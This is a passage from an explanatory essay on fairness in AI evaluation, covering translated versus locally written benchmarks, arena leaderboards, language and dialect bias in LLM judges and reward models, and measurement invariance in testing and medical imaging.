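The rankings of models on culture-bound and culture-free questions had a Kendall's τ between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings, so only 3% to 4.5% of pairs of models changed order. However, the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and hardly any choice of questions would put the smallest ahead of the largest. A buyer usually chooses among models that are much closer together.

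### What does translation fix?

Developers often test models in languages other than English by translating MMLU. This gives them a test in languages that had none and lets them compare results across languages on the same questions. But translation doesn't change the subject matter, so a question about American accounting still tests knowledge of American accounting when it is asked in Yoruba.

Translation also adds errors. Singh and colleagues started from Google Translate, and their reviewers edited 37% of the translations they checked. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. All 11 models tested had lower average scores on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of the original score. Machine translation had probably made some of the questions unanswerable. But in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated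 questions than on human-translated ones, perhaps because much of the Yoruba text they learned from was machine-translated.

The alternative is to write questions locally. MultiLoKo has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, and its makers produced them in several steps:

1. They took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language.
2. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the team dropped topics that were known worldwide.
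3. Native speakers wrote difficult questions with short answers.
4. Other people reviewed the questions and tried to answer them, and the team removed any with wrong or ambiguous answers.
5. Translators put the local questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages.

The last step allows a comparison of local and translated questions. For some languages, a model's scores on the two differed by more than 20 points. GPT-4o's differences ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, so a translated test could make it look much better or much worse at a language than a local test would.

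Scores on locally written questions are hard to compare across languages. Models got their second-highest average score in Tagalog, probably because the Tagalog questions were easier. A local test can rank models on questions about the Philippines, but it can't easily show whether a model works as well for Filipinos as for the French.

### Is it enough to rank the models?

Defenders of translated benchmarks can argue that a benchmark's scores may be wrong as long as they rank models correctly. MultiLoKo supports this argument because the 11 models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions when Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged over all languages.

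Thellmann and colleagues tested the reply within single languages by comparing translated MMLU with seven sets of questions written in the region. The last column shows how many models ranked in the top five on both tests.

| Local test | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order | Shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | about 6% | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 6% | 5 |
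| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | about 7% | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | about 8% | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 9% | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions, smaller set | 0.72 | 14% | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | about 25% | 3 |

The reply holds up well for school subjects, and better than expected for the Norwegian quiz, which has plenty of local content. It fails for facts about Sweden, where one pair in four changes order. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so some of the disagreement may come from the format.

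High agreement can also arise because strong models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the local score once they knew a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons. The evidence was fragile in two, and for facts about Sweden the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction.

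So a company that wants one general-purpose model for several countries can probably rely on a translated test to rule out weak candidates. But many decisions depend on more than how the models rank. Suppose Model 1 scores 90% in English and 60% in Yoruba, and Model 2 scores 88% and 58%. The ranking is the same in both languages, but a clinic in Nigeria needs to know that the better model gets 40% of the Yoruba questions wrong. Developers deciding which language to improve also need to know how a model's scores compare across languages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the order of languages from easiest to hardest on local questions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the order on translated ones.

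### Who votes on the leaderboards?

Some leaderboards replace fixed questions with the judgments of users. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then picks the better answer or declares a tie, or marks both as bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. The leaderboard gives each model *i* a strength *β*ᵢ, chosen so that the formula

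P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

fits the votes as closely as possible. A single *β* per model assumes that one order of quality suits everybody. If groups of users disagree, the result depends on how many votes each group casts.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users up to January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, while Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%. Suppose one model beats another in 55% of votes on English prompts but only 35% of votes on all others. If 77% of votes are on English prompts, the first model wins 50.4% overall and ranks higher, although users of other languages prefer its rival by nearly two to one.

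Little else is known about the voters. They were unpaid volunteers who did not have to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A pollster could correct for a sample with too many young men, but only by knowing who was in it. The voters also change over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, so a model's rating may reflect different groups of people from one year to the next.

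Users seem to vote with some care. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, compared users' votes with the choices of four PhD students on English conversations. Excluding ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. This is good evidence that users weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that they represent anyone else, because four PhD students may well share the tastes of people who test chatbots for fun.

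*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised how the arena treats companies. According to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), it found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result, and that the arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones. Both practices give a few companies more information about what the arena's voters like, and a reason to train models for those preferences.

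An arena ranking is most useful to someone whose users resemble the voters. Separate rankings for each language, a form of disaggregated evaluation, are better for everyone else. The arena publishes these for several large languages, but smaller languages may have too few votes for a ranking.

### Have the gaps closed by 2026?

Recent models score high on the older multiple-choice tests. In Global MMLU's 2024 results, large open models averaged 62% on culture-free questions and 67% on culture-bound ones. Anthropic's models of June 2026 scored 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU, a test in Indian languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses exam questions from many countries. The 2026 scores come from a reader's comment in the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

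An average can still hide poor performance in one language. If scores were 94% in 41 languages and 60% in another, the average would be 93.2%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still warned that the model's output quality varies by language.

Multilingual benchmarks may also measure factual knowledge more than language ability. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that six leading open models ranked much the same on INCLUDE as on a hard English knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.83. INCLUDE's correlation with arena ratings in seven languages was −0.26, but with only six models, the true correlation could be zero or even moderately positive. One model's mistakes on INCLUDE are stronger evidence, because in Bengali and Chinese more than 96% of them came from not knowing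 a fact and hardly any from misunderstanding the question. A model can therefore get a good score on INCLUDE even if it writes Bengali poorly.

Tests that require models to write in a language still show large gaps between languages. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English texts into other languages and back. A language model then compared the results with the originals and graded them, which can introduce its own bias. On the 100-point scale, a score under 80 means that a human should check the translation. Open models scored above 88 for widely used languages but below 50 for languages with little training data.

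The gap between these low-resource languages and high-resource ones is narrowing. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average translation scores for the low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and that the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

Knowledge of local culture is harder to assess, because the detailed results are for older models. *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on festivals, crafts and other traditions from 144 countries. The questions were in English, so weak skills in other languages can't explain the differences between regions. The largest open models, answering questions about pictures in their own words, got 24.0% right for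 Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. The regional differences flattened out on easier tasks, such as choosing a tradition's region of origin from a list. A multiple-choice test could suggest that a gap has closed when models still can't answer the same kind of question without a list of options. Current models would surely do better than those of early 2025, but a higher average would not show whether the difference between regions had shrunk. Developers could find out by running their new models on GIMMICK and MultiLoKo and publishing the score for every region and language.

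## Are automated judges neutral between languages and dialects?

Chatbot advice and student essays have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice benchmarks, and paying people to grade millions of texts is slow and expensive. Developers therefore leave much of the grading to other models. An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a text and grading instructions, such as to rate the text from 1 to 5. A reward model needs no instructions. It is trained to give a text a numerical score that stands in for human preference, usually by learning from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred. Developers then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

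An automated judge can score a single answer or choose between two. Choosing is enough to rank two chatbots, but a company that wants to block every answer below a threshold needs scores. Developers mostly check judges by their pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge puts the preferred answer first. A judge can do well on this check and still treat languages very differently.

### The same answers in 23 languages

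Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same content in 23 languages. The content came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, and from a multilingual version that the researchers describe as professionally translated and checked. For scores given to single answers, the researchers used only the worse answers, whose scores spread more widely over the scale.

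The LLM judges gave an average of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. Greek and Persian also scored high, while English, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models produced a similar order, with English last. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and for the reward models the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its score was −0.81. Indonesian was an exception, because it has fewer resources than German but got lower scores from the reward models. The study included no language with very little data, such as Yoruba.

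Translation could explain part of the gap between English and the other languages, if translators corrected some of the faults in the bad answers. It is less likely to explain the half-point gap between Hindi and Italian, because both are translations. The LLM judges also received their instructions in the language of the answer, so the wording of those instructions may have shifted their scores. But the reward models received no instructions and showed much the same pattern.

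A difference of half a point matters more when a threshold decides which answers are accepted. For each model and type of task, Zhou and colleagues set a single threshold across all languages so that about half of the answers passed. Across the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 43 percentage points on difficult chat prompts, 37 on safety prompts and 20 on reasoning. One reward model accepted 23% of English answers to safety prompts and 67% of Ukrainian ones. A harmful answer could therefore be more likely to pass a safety filter in Ukrainian than in English.

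A threshold in the middle of the range makes these gaps look especially large, because many answers score close to it. With a much stricter threshold, the gap in percentage points would probably shrink while the ratio between the rates grew, as in the police face search.

Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. Both are now well behind the leading models, which may behave differently.

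### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

The table shows invented scores for three prompts. Each answer gets half a point more in Hindi than in English.

| | English, better answer | English, worse answer | Hindi, better answer | Hindi, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Prompt 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The judge ranks every pair correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But with a threshold of 3, it accepts two of the six English answers and five of the six Hindi ones, including two that are the worse answers in their pairs.

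More generally, suppose the score of an answer *x* in language *ℓ* is

*s*(*x*, *ℓ*) = *q*(*x*) + *b*(*ℓ*),

where *q* depends on the answer's content and *b* is a bonus for the language. For two answers in the same language,

*s*(*x*₁, *ℓ*) − *s*(*x*₂, *ℓ*) = *q*(*x*₁) − *q*(*x*₂).

If a reward model adds the same bonus to every response in a language, the bonus cancels when two responses in that language are compared, however large it is. Many reward models learn only from the difference between two responses' scores, using the same kind of formula that Chatbot Arena uses to turn votes into ratings. Training on pairs in the same language therefore provides no signal to remove the bonus.

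Real judges also make mistakes in ranking. Pairwise accuracy exceeded 90% for many combinations of judge, language and task, but the averages for the eight judges ranged from 80% to 91%. Even where accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages.

Zhou and colleagues also tried subtracting each language's average bonus, which has the same effect as giving each language its own threshold. This cut the average gap for the reward models from 33 points to 12. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores differs between languages and the bonus varies between answers. Per-language thresholds also depend on software that identifies the language, which is unreliable on text that mixes languages. Still, a separate threshold is in principle easier to justify here than in lending or lung tests, because the translated answers have the same content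 and the correction is therefore unlikely to hide a real difference in quality.

### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

Language models usually work worse in languages with less training data, so the higher scores are surprising. Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are more lenient when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable each answer was according to the language model underlying each reward model. This measure sums the negative log probabilities over the whole answer, whereas perplexity is based on their average. For one of these models, the sum averaged 9,441 per answer in Hebrew and 3,603 in English. Across the 23 languages, with all four reward models combined, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average score. Other measures of uncertainty gave similar results. For example, two LLM judges gave higher scores in languages where five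 repeated judgments of the same answer disagreed more.

Uncertainty can be only part of the cause. After the researchers controlled for uncertainty, the language of an answer still helped predict its score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to less probable answers to chat prompts, although the theory predicts higher scores. Hebrew also differs from English in script and many other ways, not only in how uncertain the models are, and a correlation across 23 languages can't separate these factors.

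### Judges that prefer English

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict these results. In the study, seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to MMLU questions in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance.

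In a second test, one answer was in English and the other in another language, and the instructions told the judge to ignore the language. The researchers measured the preference for English as

(accuracy when the English answer is right) − (accuracy when the other answer is right).

A judge with accuracies of 85% and 65% would have a 20-point preference. When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When the question was in the other language, the judges were split. Aya Expanse still preferred English almost every time, while M-Prometheus, which its developers trained specifically as a multilingual judge, usually preferred the other language.

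The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because the 23-language study included both models too. When Aya Expanse scored one answer at a time in that study, it gave an average of 4.3 in Hindi and 3.8 in English.

The difference between the tasks probably explains part of it. A judge may apply a lenient standard when it sees a single Hindi answer, but that standard matters less when the judge is comparing the answer with an English one. In the second test, one answer was also always in a different language from the question. Judges may mark an answer down for this mismatch, which would explain why the preference for English was less consistent when the question was in another language. In the 23-language study, the question and answer were always in the same language.

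*Fairness or Fluency?* found that M-Prometheus slightly preferred the answer with the lower perplexity. This agrees with the other study, in which most reward models gave lower scores to less probable chat answers within a language. But perplexity left much of the language preference unexplained, especially for Yoruba.

Nobody has yet explained why the bonus disappears in a direct comparison. It must depend on the context, because a judge that added half a point to every Hindi answer should also prefer a Hindi answer to an equally good English one.

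Earlier research on single answers makes this harder to explain. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages, including *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). By contrast, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that GPT-4's scores were too high. These studies all used the same kind of task, so the task can't explain the disagreement. The choice of languages might, since a judge could score too high in Greek, which it processes fairly well, and too low in Yoruba, which it processes very poorly. Researchers could test this by giving the same judges the same answers in both tasks, with Swahili and Yoruba included.

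### African American Language

Judges can also treat dialects of one language differently. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench prompts and their answers. Rule-based software converted the texts from mainstream English into African American Language.

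The reward models' pairwise accuracy was an average of 4 percentage points lower in African American Language than in mainstream English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in African American Language it scored an answer that gave a number higher.

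The models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than the converted version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

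The results were mixed for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream English versions, six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. The effect sizes on the converted text may therefore partly reflect lower scores for unnatural writing. Reviewers had rated one conversion tool's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tweets are also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts and reward models are built to score replies.

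*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which artificial dialect text understates the effect of real dialect. Given real texts in the dialect, all six language models tested favored standard English continuations. This is evidence that the bias is real, but these were general language models, so the size of the bias in reward models is still uncertain.

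The bias a judge shows also depends on the question it is asked. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs rate 2,019 of the same tweet pairs for traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three rated the African American version less favourably on nearly every trait, although reward models had been divided over which version was better. When the two versions appeared side by side, DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent among other versions of Llama. An employer who tested a judge on one application at a time could therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks applicants against each other.

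### Non-native writers

AI-writing detectors have wrongly flagged many non-native writers' work as AI-generated, and automated graders can also disadvantage these writers. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions that native speakers had rewritten without changing the meaning. In the study, 1,536 native speakers each read one email and rated its writer on a five-point scale. They rated the writers of the original emails 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (traits such as intelligence and competence) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (traits such as being considerate and trustworthy).

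Six LLM judges also rated the learners lower on solidarity, fluency and status, although they had no information about who had written the emails. The gaps in their ratings were mostly smaller than those in the human ratings, and none was larger than 0.38 points for solidarity. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.95 for fluency, but its gap for status, 0.62, was slightly larger than the human one.

The models' scores also differed significantly by learners' first language in 17 of 18 combinations of model and rating. The human ratings showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that people treated all learners alike. Each email had only about four human raters, and their personal differences could easily hide a small effect.

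Automated essay scores can also vary with the writer's first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a fine-tuned open model to grade 12,100 TOEFL essays by writers with 11 different first languages. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than essays by speakers of East Asian languages. It placed 52% of the low-band essays by European-language speakers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers.

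The model may have scored the German speakers' medium essays higher because they were better, not because it was biased. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the German speakers' medium essays were probably closer to the top of it, since human raters put 61% of all the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The public data don't include the exact human scores, which would show how much of the gap this explains.

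### What would a neutral judge be?

Even the exact scores would show only whether the model agrees with human raters, which is the usual test of a good judge. By that test, most of the LLM judges of the Japanese emails could improve by rating the learners as even less considerate, until they matched the 0.49-point gap in the human ratings. Since the emails said the same things, the judges would mainly be reproducing the raters' prejudice more closely.

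A developer could instead require the same score for the same content in any language or dialect. This makes sense for accuracy, safety and consideration, but not for fluency. A learner's email may really be harder to read, and a language exam is supposed to measure fluency. Consistency is also not enough, because a judge that gave every text a 3 would be consistent but couldn't tell good texts from bad ones. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) therefore measures judges' accuracy as well as their consistency across languages.

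Averaging several judges doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same software work, out of 100, with instructions in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English on average, and 11 points lower in Spanish. To correct such differences, they estimate how far judge *j* departs from its usual strictness in language *ℓ*:

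(*j*'s average in *ℓ*) − (*j*'s overall average) − (all judges' average in *ℓ*) + (all judges' overall average).

They then subtract this amount from the judge's scores. On a separate set of questions in seven languages, the correction raised agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. But it does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds five points in Hindi, the first and third terms both rise by five and cancel, as do the smaller changes in the other two. The higher scores for Hindi in the 23-language study are largely a shared bias, since nearly all the judges had it. Removing it requires outside information, such as human ratings or the knowledge that the texts are translations of each other.

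Developers who use human ratings have to decide whose ratings to use. Speakers of the dialect are the obvious choice, but they may not want what an outsider expects. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some may therefore be happy with replies in mainstream English, but the reward models in *Rejected Dialects* would push a chatbot towards such replies whether or not speakers wanted them.

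*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that human graders also adjust their expectations when they have information about the writer, and suggests that an LLM without this information may default to the standard of an idealised native speaker. That standard would be wrong for a beginners' class, though it might suit a test for professional translators.

A judge can be neutral only with respect to a particular quality and purpose. If dialect shouldn't affect a score, developers can test the judge on pairs of texts with the same content in different dialects and treat any consistent gap in scores as an error. They can also check some scores against objective facts, such as whether a program runs. To score fluency, they have to state the standard they expect writers to meet and show that the task requires it.

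## How do we know that a fairness test measures fairness?

A test for bias is a measurement, and like the system it checks, it can be badly designed. It may show a disparity that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Constructs and proxies

Nobody can directly observe teaching ability, the risk that someone will commit a crime, or fairness. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. They measure it through a proxy, something observable that they assume is related to it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its proxy. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for medical need is one example. Another is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over one month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and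 another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

A good measure has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Many US school districts score teachers by the change in their students' test results. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure also has to be valid, meaning it captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects.

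| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit unsolved crimes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher gets a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
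| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Medical costs partly reflect access to care |
| Predictive | Is it related to the outcomes it should be related to? | Black and White patients with the same predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Students from rich families have low incomes but good health, so income is a poor measure of their social position |
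| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is valid if both have the same flaw. Two risk scores that predict arrests tend to agree with each other even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

Fairness is especially hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values. ProPublica wanted equal error rates across races, Northpointe wanted flagged defendants of every race to be equally likely to reoffend, and no calculation can show which of these is fairness. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that presenting the choice as mathematics hides it from the people it affects. They are right about the choice of metric, but part of the dispute was factual, because it concerned whether arrests reflect reoffending equally well for Black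 and White defendants.

### Equal scores for equal ability

Educational testing has a precise definition of a test that treats groups alike. Let *θ* be a person's true level of a trait, *X* their test score and *G* their group. The test has measurement invariance if

*f*(*X* | *θ*) = *f*(*X* | *θ*, *G*),

where *f* is the distribution of scores. Once you know someone's ability, learning their group tells you nothing more about the score they are likely to get. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from *θ*.

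Suppose that on 20 of a test's 100 questions, members of group B are 15 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than equally able members of group A. An arithmetic question about cricket scores could have this effect on people who have never seen cricket. Group B then scores 20 × 0.15 = 3 marks lower on average, even if the two groups are equally able.

Test makers look for such questions by checking for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that a question is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. A simple version works as follows:

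1. Estimate each person's ability from their total score.
2. Compare people from the two groups who have the same estimate.
3. Flag any question that one group answers correctly significantly less often.
4. Estimate ability again without the flagged questions, and repeat.

The last step matters because the flawed questions distort the first estimate. In the example, someone in B with the same total score as someone in A is really about 3 marks better. If the questions are otherwise equally hard, B will do 12 points worse than A on the 20 flawed questions and 3 points better on the other 80, so the first round could wrongly flag the 80 sound questions as favouring B.

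Comparing how people with the same total score do on each question can't reveal a flaw that all the questions share. Suppose a flaw made group B 15 percentage points less likely to answer each of 100 questions correctly. B would lose 15 marks on average, but people from either group with the same total score would do equally well on every question. The analysis would find nothing, and the gap would look like a difference in ability. A flagged question isn't necessarily unfair either, because it may test a relevant skill that one group has had less chance to learn, so someone still has to read the question and judge it.

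### Differential item functioning in language model benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models, though so far mostly with languages or families of models as the groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 open models the same questions in several languages. They used a standard formula from educational testing,

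P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A question shows DIF if its *b* differs between English and another language after allowing for how hard the language is overall.

On average, 48.3% of the questions tested in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU were significantly harder or easier in translation. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%. The maths result is surprising because arithmetic is the same in every language. Translation errors may explain part of it, and a developer could fix or drop the affected questions.

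All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for leading systems. Dhar and colleagues also had to decide which questions to treat as equally hard in both languages. They used the quarter whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, but a stable ranking doesn't prove that a question is fair. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the added difficulty would be counted as weaker ability of the models in that language.

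Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of similar ability. They then ranked the models again on the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences. The overall rankings barely changed. But when two models from different families had scored within one percentage point of each other, they swapped places 31% to 47% of the time in four of five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves of the same make-up. Zheng and Yang don't call the removed questions unfair, since a family may be good at a particular skill. Still, a buyer shouldn't give much weight to a lead of less than a point.

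### Why fair measurement and equal prediction conflict

A college or an employer may care less about *θ* than about what a score predicts. It would like people with the same score to do equally well later, whatever their group. With *Y* as later performance, this is

*f*(*Y* | *X*) = *f*(*Y* | *X*, *G*),

which psychologists call prediction invariance. Calibration within groups is a version of it for risk scores.

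The psychologist Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that, under a standard model of test scores, a test generally can't have both properties if the groups differ in average ability. The reason is that every real test contains some luck. Let *ρ* be the test's reliability, here the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability, and let *μ* be the group's average. The best estimate of a person's ability is then

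*ρX* + (1 − *ρ*)*μ*.

Suppose the test measures both groups in the same way with a reliability of 0.8, and that group A averages 100 and group B averages 90. If someone from A scores 100, the best estimate of their ability is 100. If someone from B scores 100, the best estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. A high score in B is a little more likely to be luck, because high ability is rarer there. If later performance depends on ability, a college that uses A's formula for everybody will slightly overestimate how well its students from B will do.

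The test maker could remove this difference by making the test unfair. If it gave everyone in B 2.5 points less than they deserved, a score of 100 would predict the same ability in both groups. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, consider this a strong reason to define test bias by measurement rather than prediction. They add that prediction depends on which outcome someone chooses and when they measure it. The argument is convincing for the test itself. But nobody can observe *θ*, so a claim of fair measurement always depends on a statistical model, while a college can check its predictions against its students' grades.

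Fair measurement doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and neither does calibration. Borsboom and colleagues imagine two groups in which everyone is good enough to pass. In the lower group, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In the higher group, the shares are reversed. The test measures ability with random error and rejects anyone who scores below 0. It wrongly rejects 16% of people at level 1 and 2% at level 2, whatever their group. Overall, it rejects 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13% of the lower group and 5% of the higher group, because more of the lower group is near the cut-off. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalised Borsboom and colleagues' formal results, but this example doesn't depend on them because it uses only arithmetic.

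Real tests can also fail the measurement standard. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) analysed data on students at 176 US colleges and universities. They rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admissions test, in 74.5% of comparisons of Black and White students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on average than White students with the same underlying ability. "Ability" here means whatever the admissions measures have in common, and the method assumes that at least one of those measures is fair to both groups.

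Earlier research found that standardised tests predict better results for ethnic minority students than they go on to achieve, so the tests seem to favour these students when judged by prediction. Culpepper and colleagues' measurement analysis, however, suggests that the mathematics test marks Black students down.

### The chest X-ray dispute

An evaluation can also create or exaggerate a disparity, as a dispute over chest X-rays shows. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large collections of X-rays and on a combination of several sources. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". The models more often underdiagnosed groups that the health system has historically served badly, such as Black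 and female patients, and the rates were higher still for some combinations, such as Hispanic women. A hospital that used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first could delay these patients' treatment.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment couldn't show whether the models were biased. They raised three problems.

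The first is label errors. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and both the software and the radiologists make mistakes. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in both groups and clears every healthy patient. The records list 100 patients in each group as ill. Group A's records are correct, but ten of the patients listed in group B are healthy. The model clears those ten and misses nine of the 90 who are ill, so the measured underdiagnosis rate is 19% for B and 10% for A.

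Label errors can hide bias as well. If radiologists overlook disease more often in group B, a model can learn to make the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct answers. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test data, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did, doesn't reveal the bias, because both parts contain the same kind of errors.

A fairness test can also show a gap between groups because their cases in the test set differ. Suppose a model misses 5% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones in every group. If half of group A's cases are mild and 80% of group B's are, the model misses 15% of A's cases and 21% of B's. Differences in age or in the mix of diseases can have the same effect.

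Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to using a single threshold for all patients. As in the police face search, if one group gets lower scores, a shared threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms in that group.

If the labels are wrong, the extra underdiagnosis may not exist. But if the cause is a different mix of cases or a badly placed threshold, the model does miss a larger share of ill patients in group B. The cause affects the choice of remedy, but the patients are missed either way. So these objections weaken the claim that the models themselves are biased more than the claim that these patients would be worse off.

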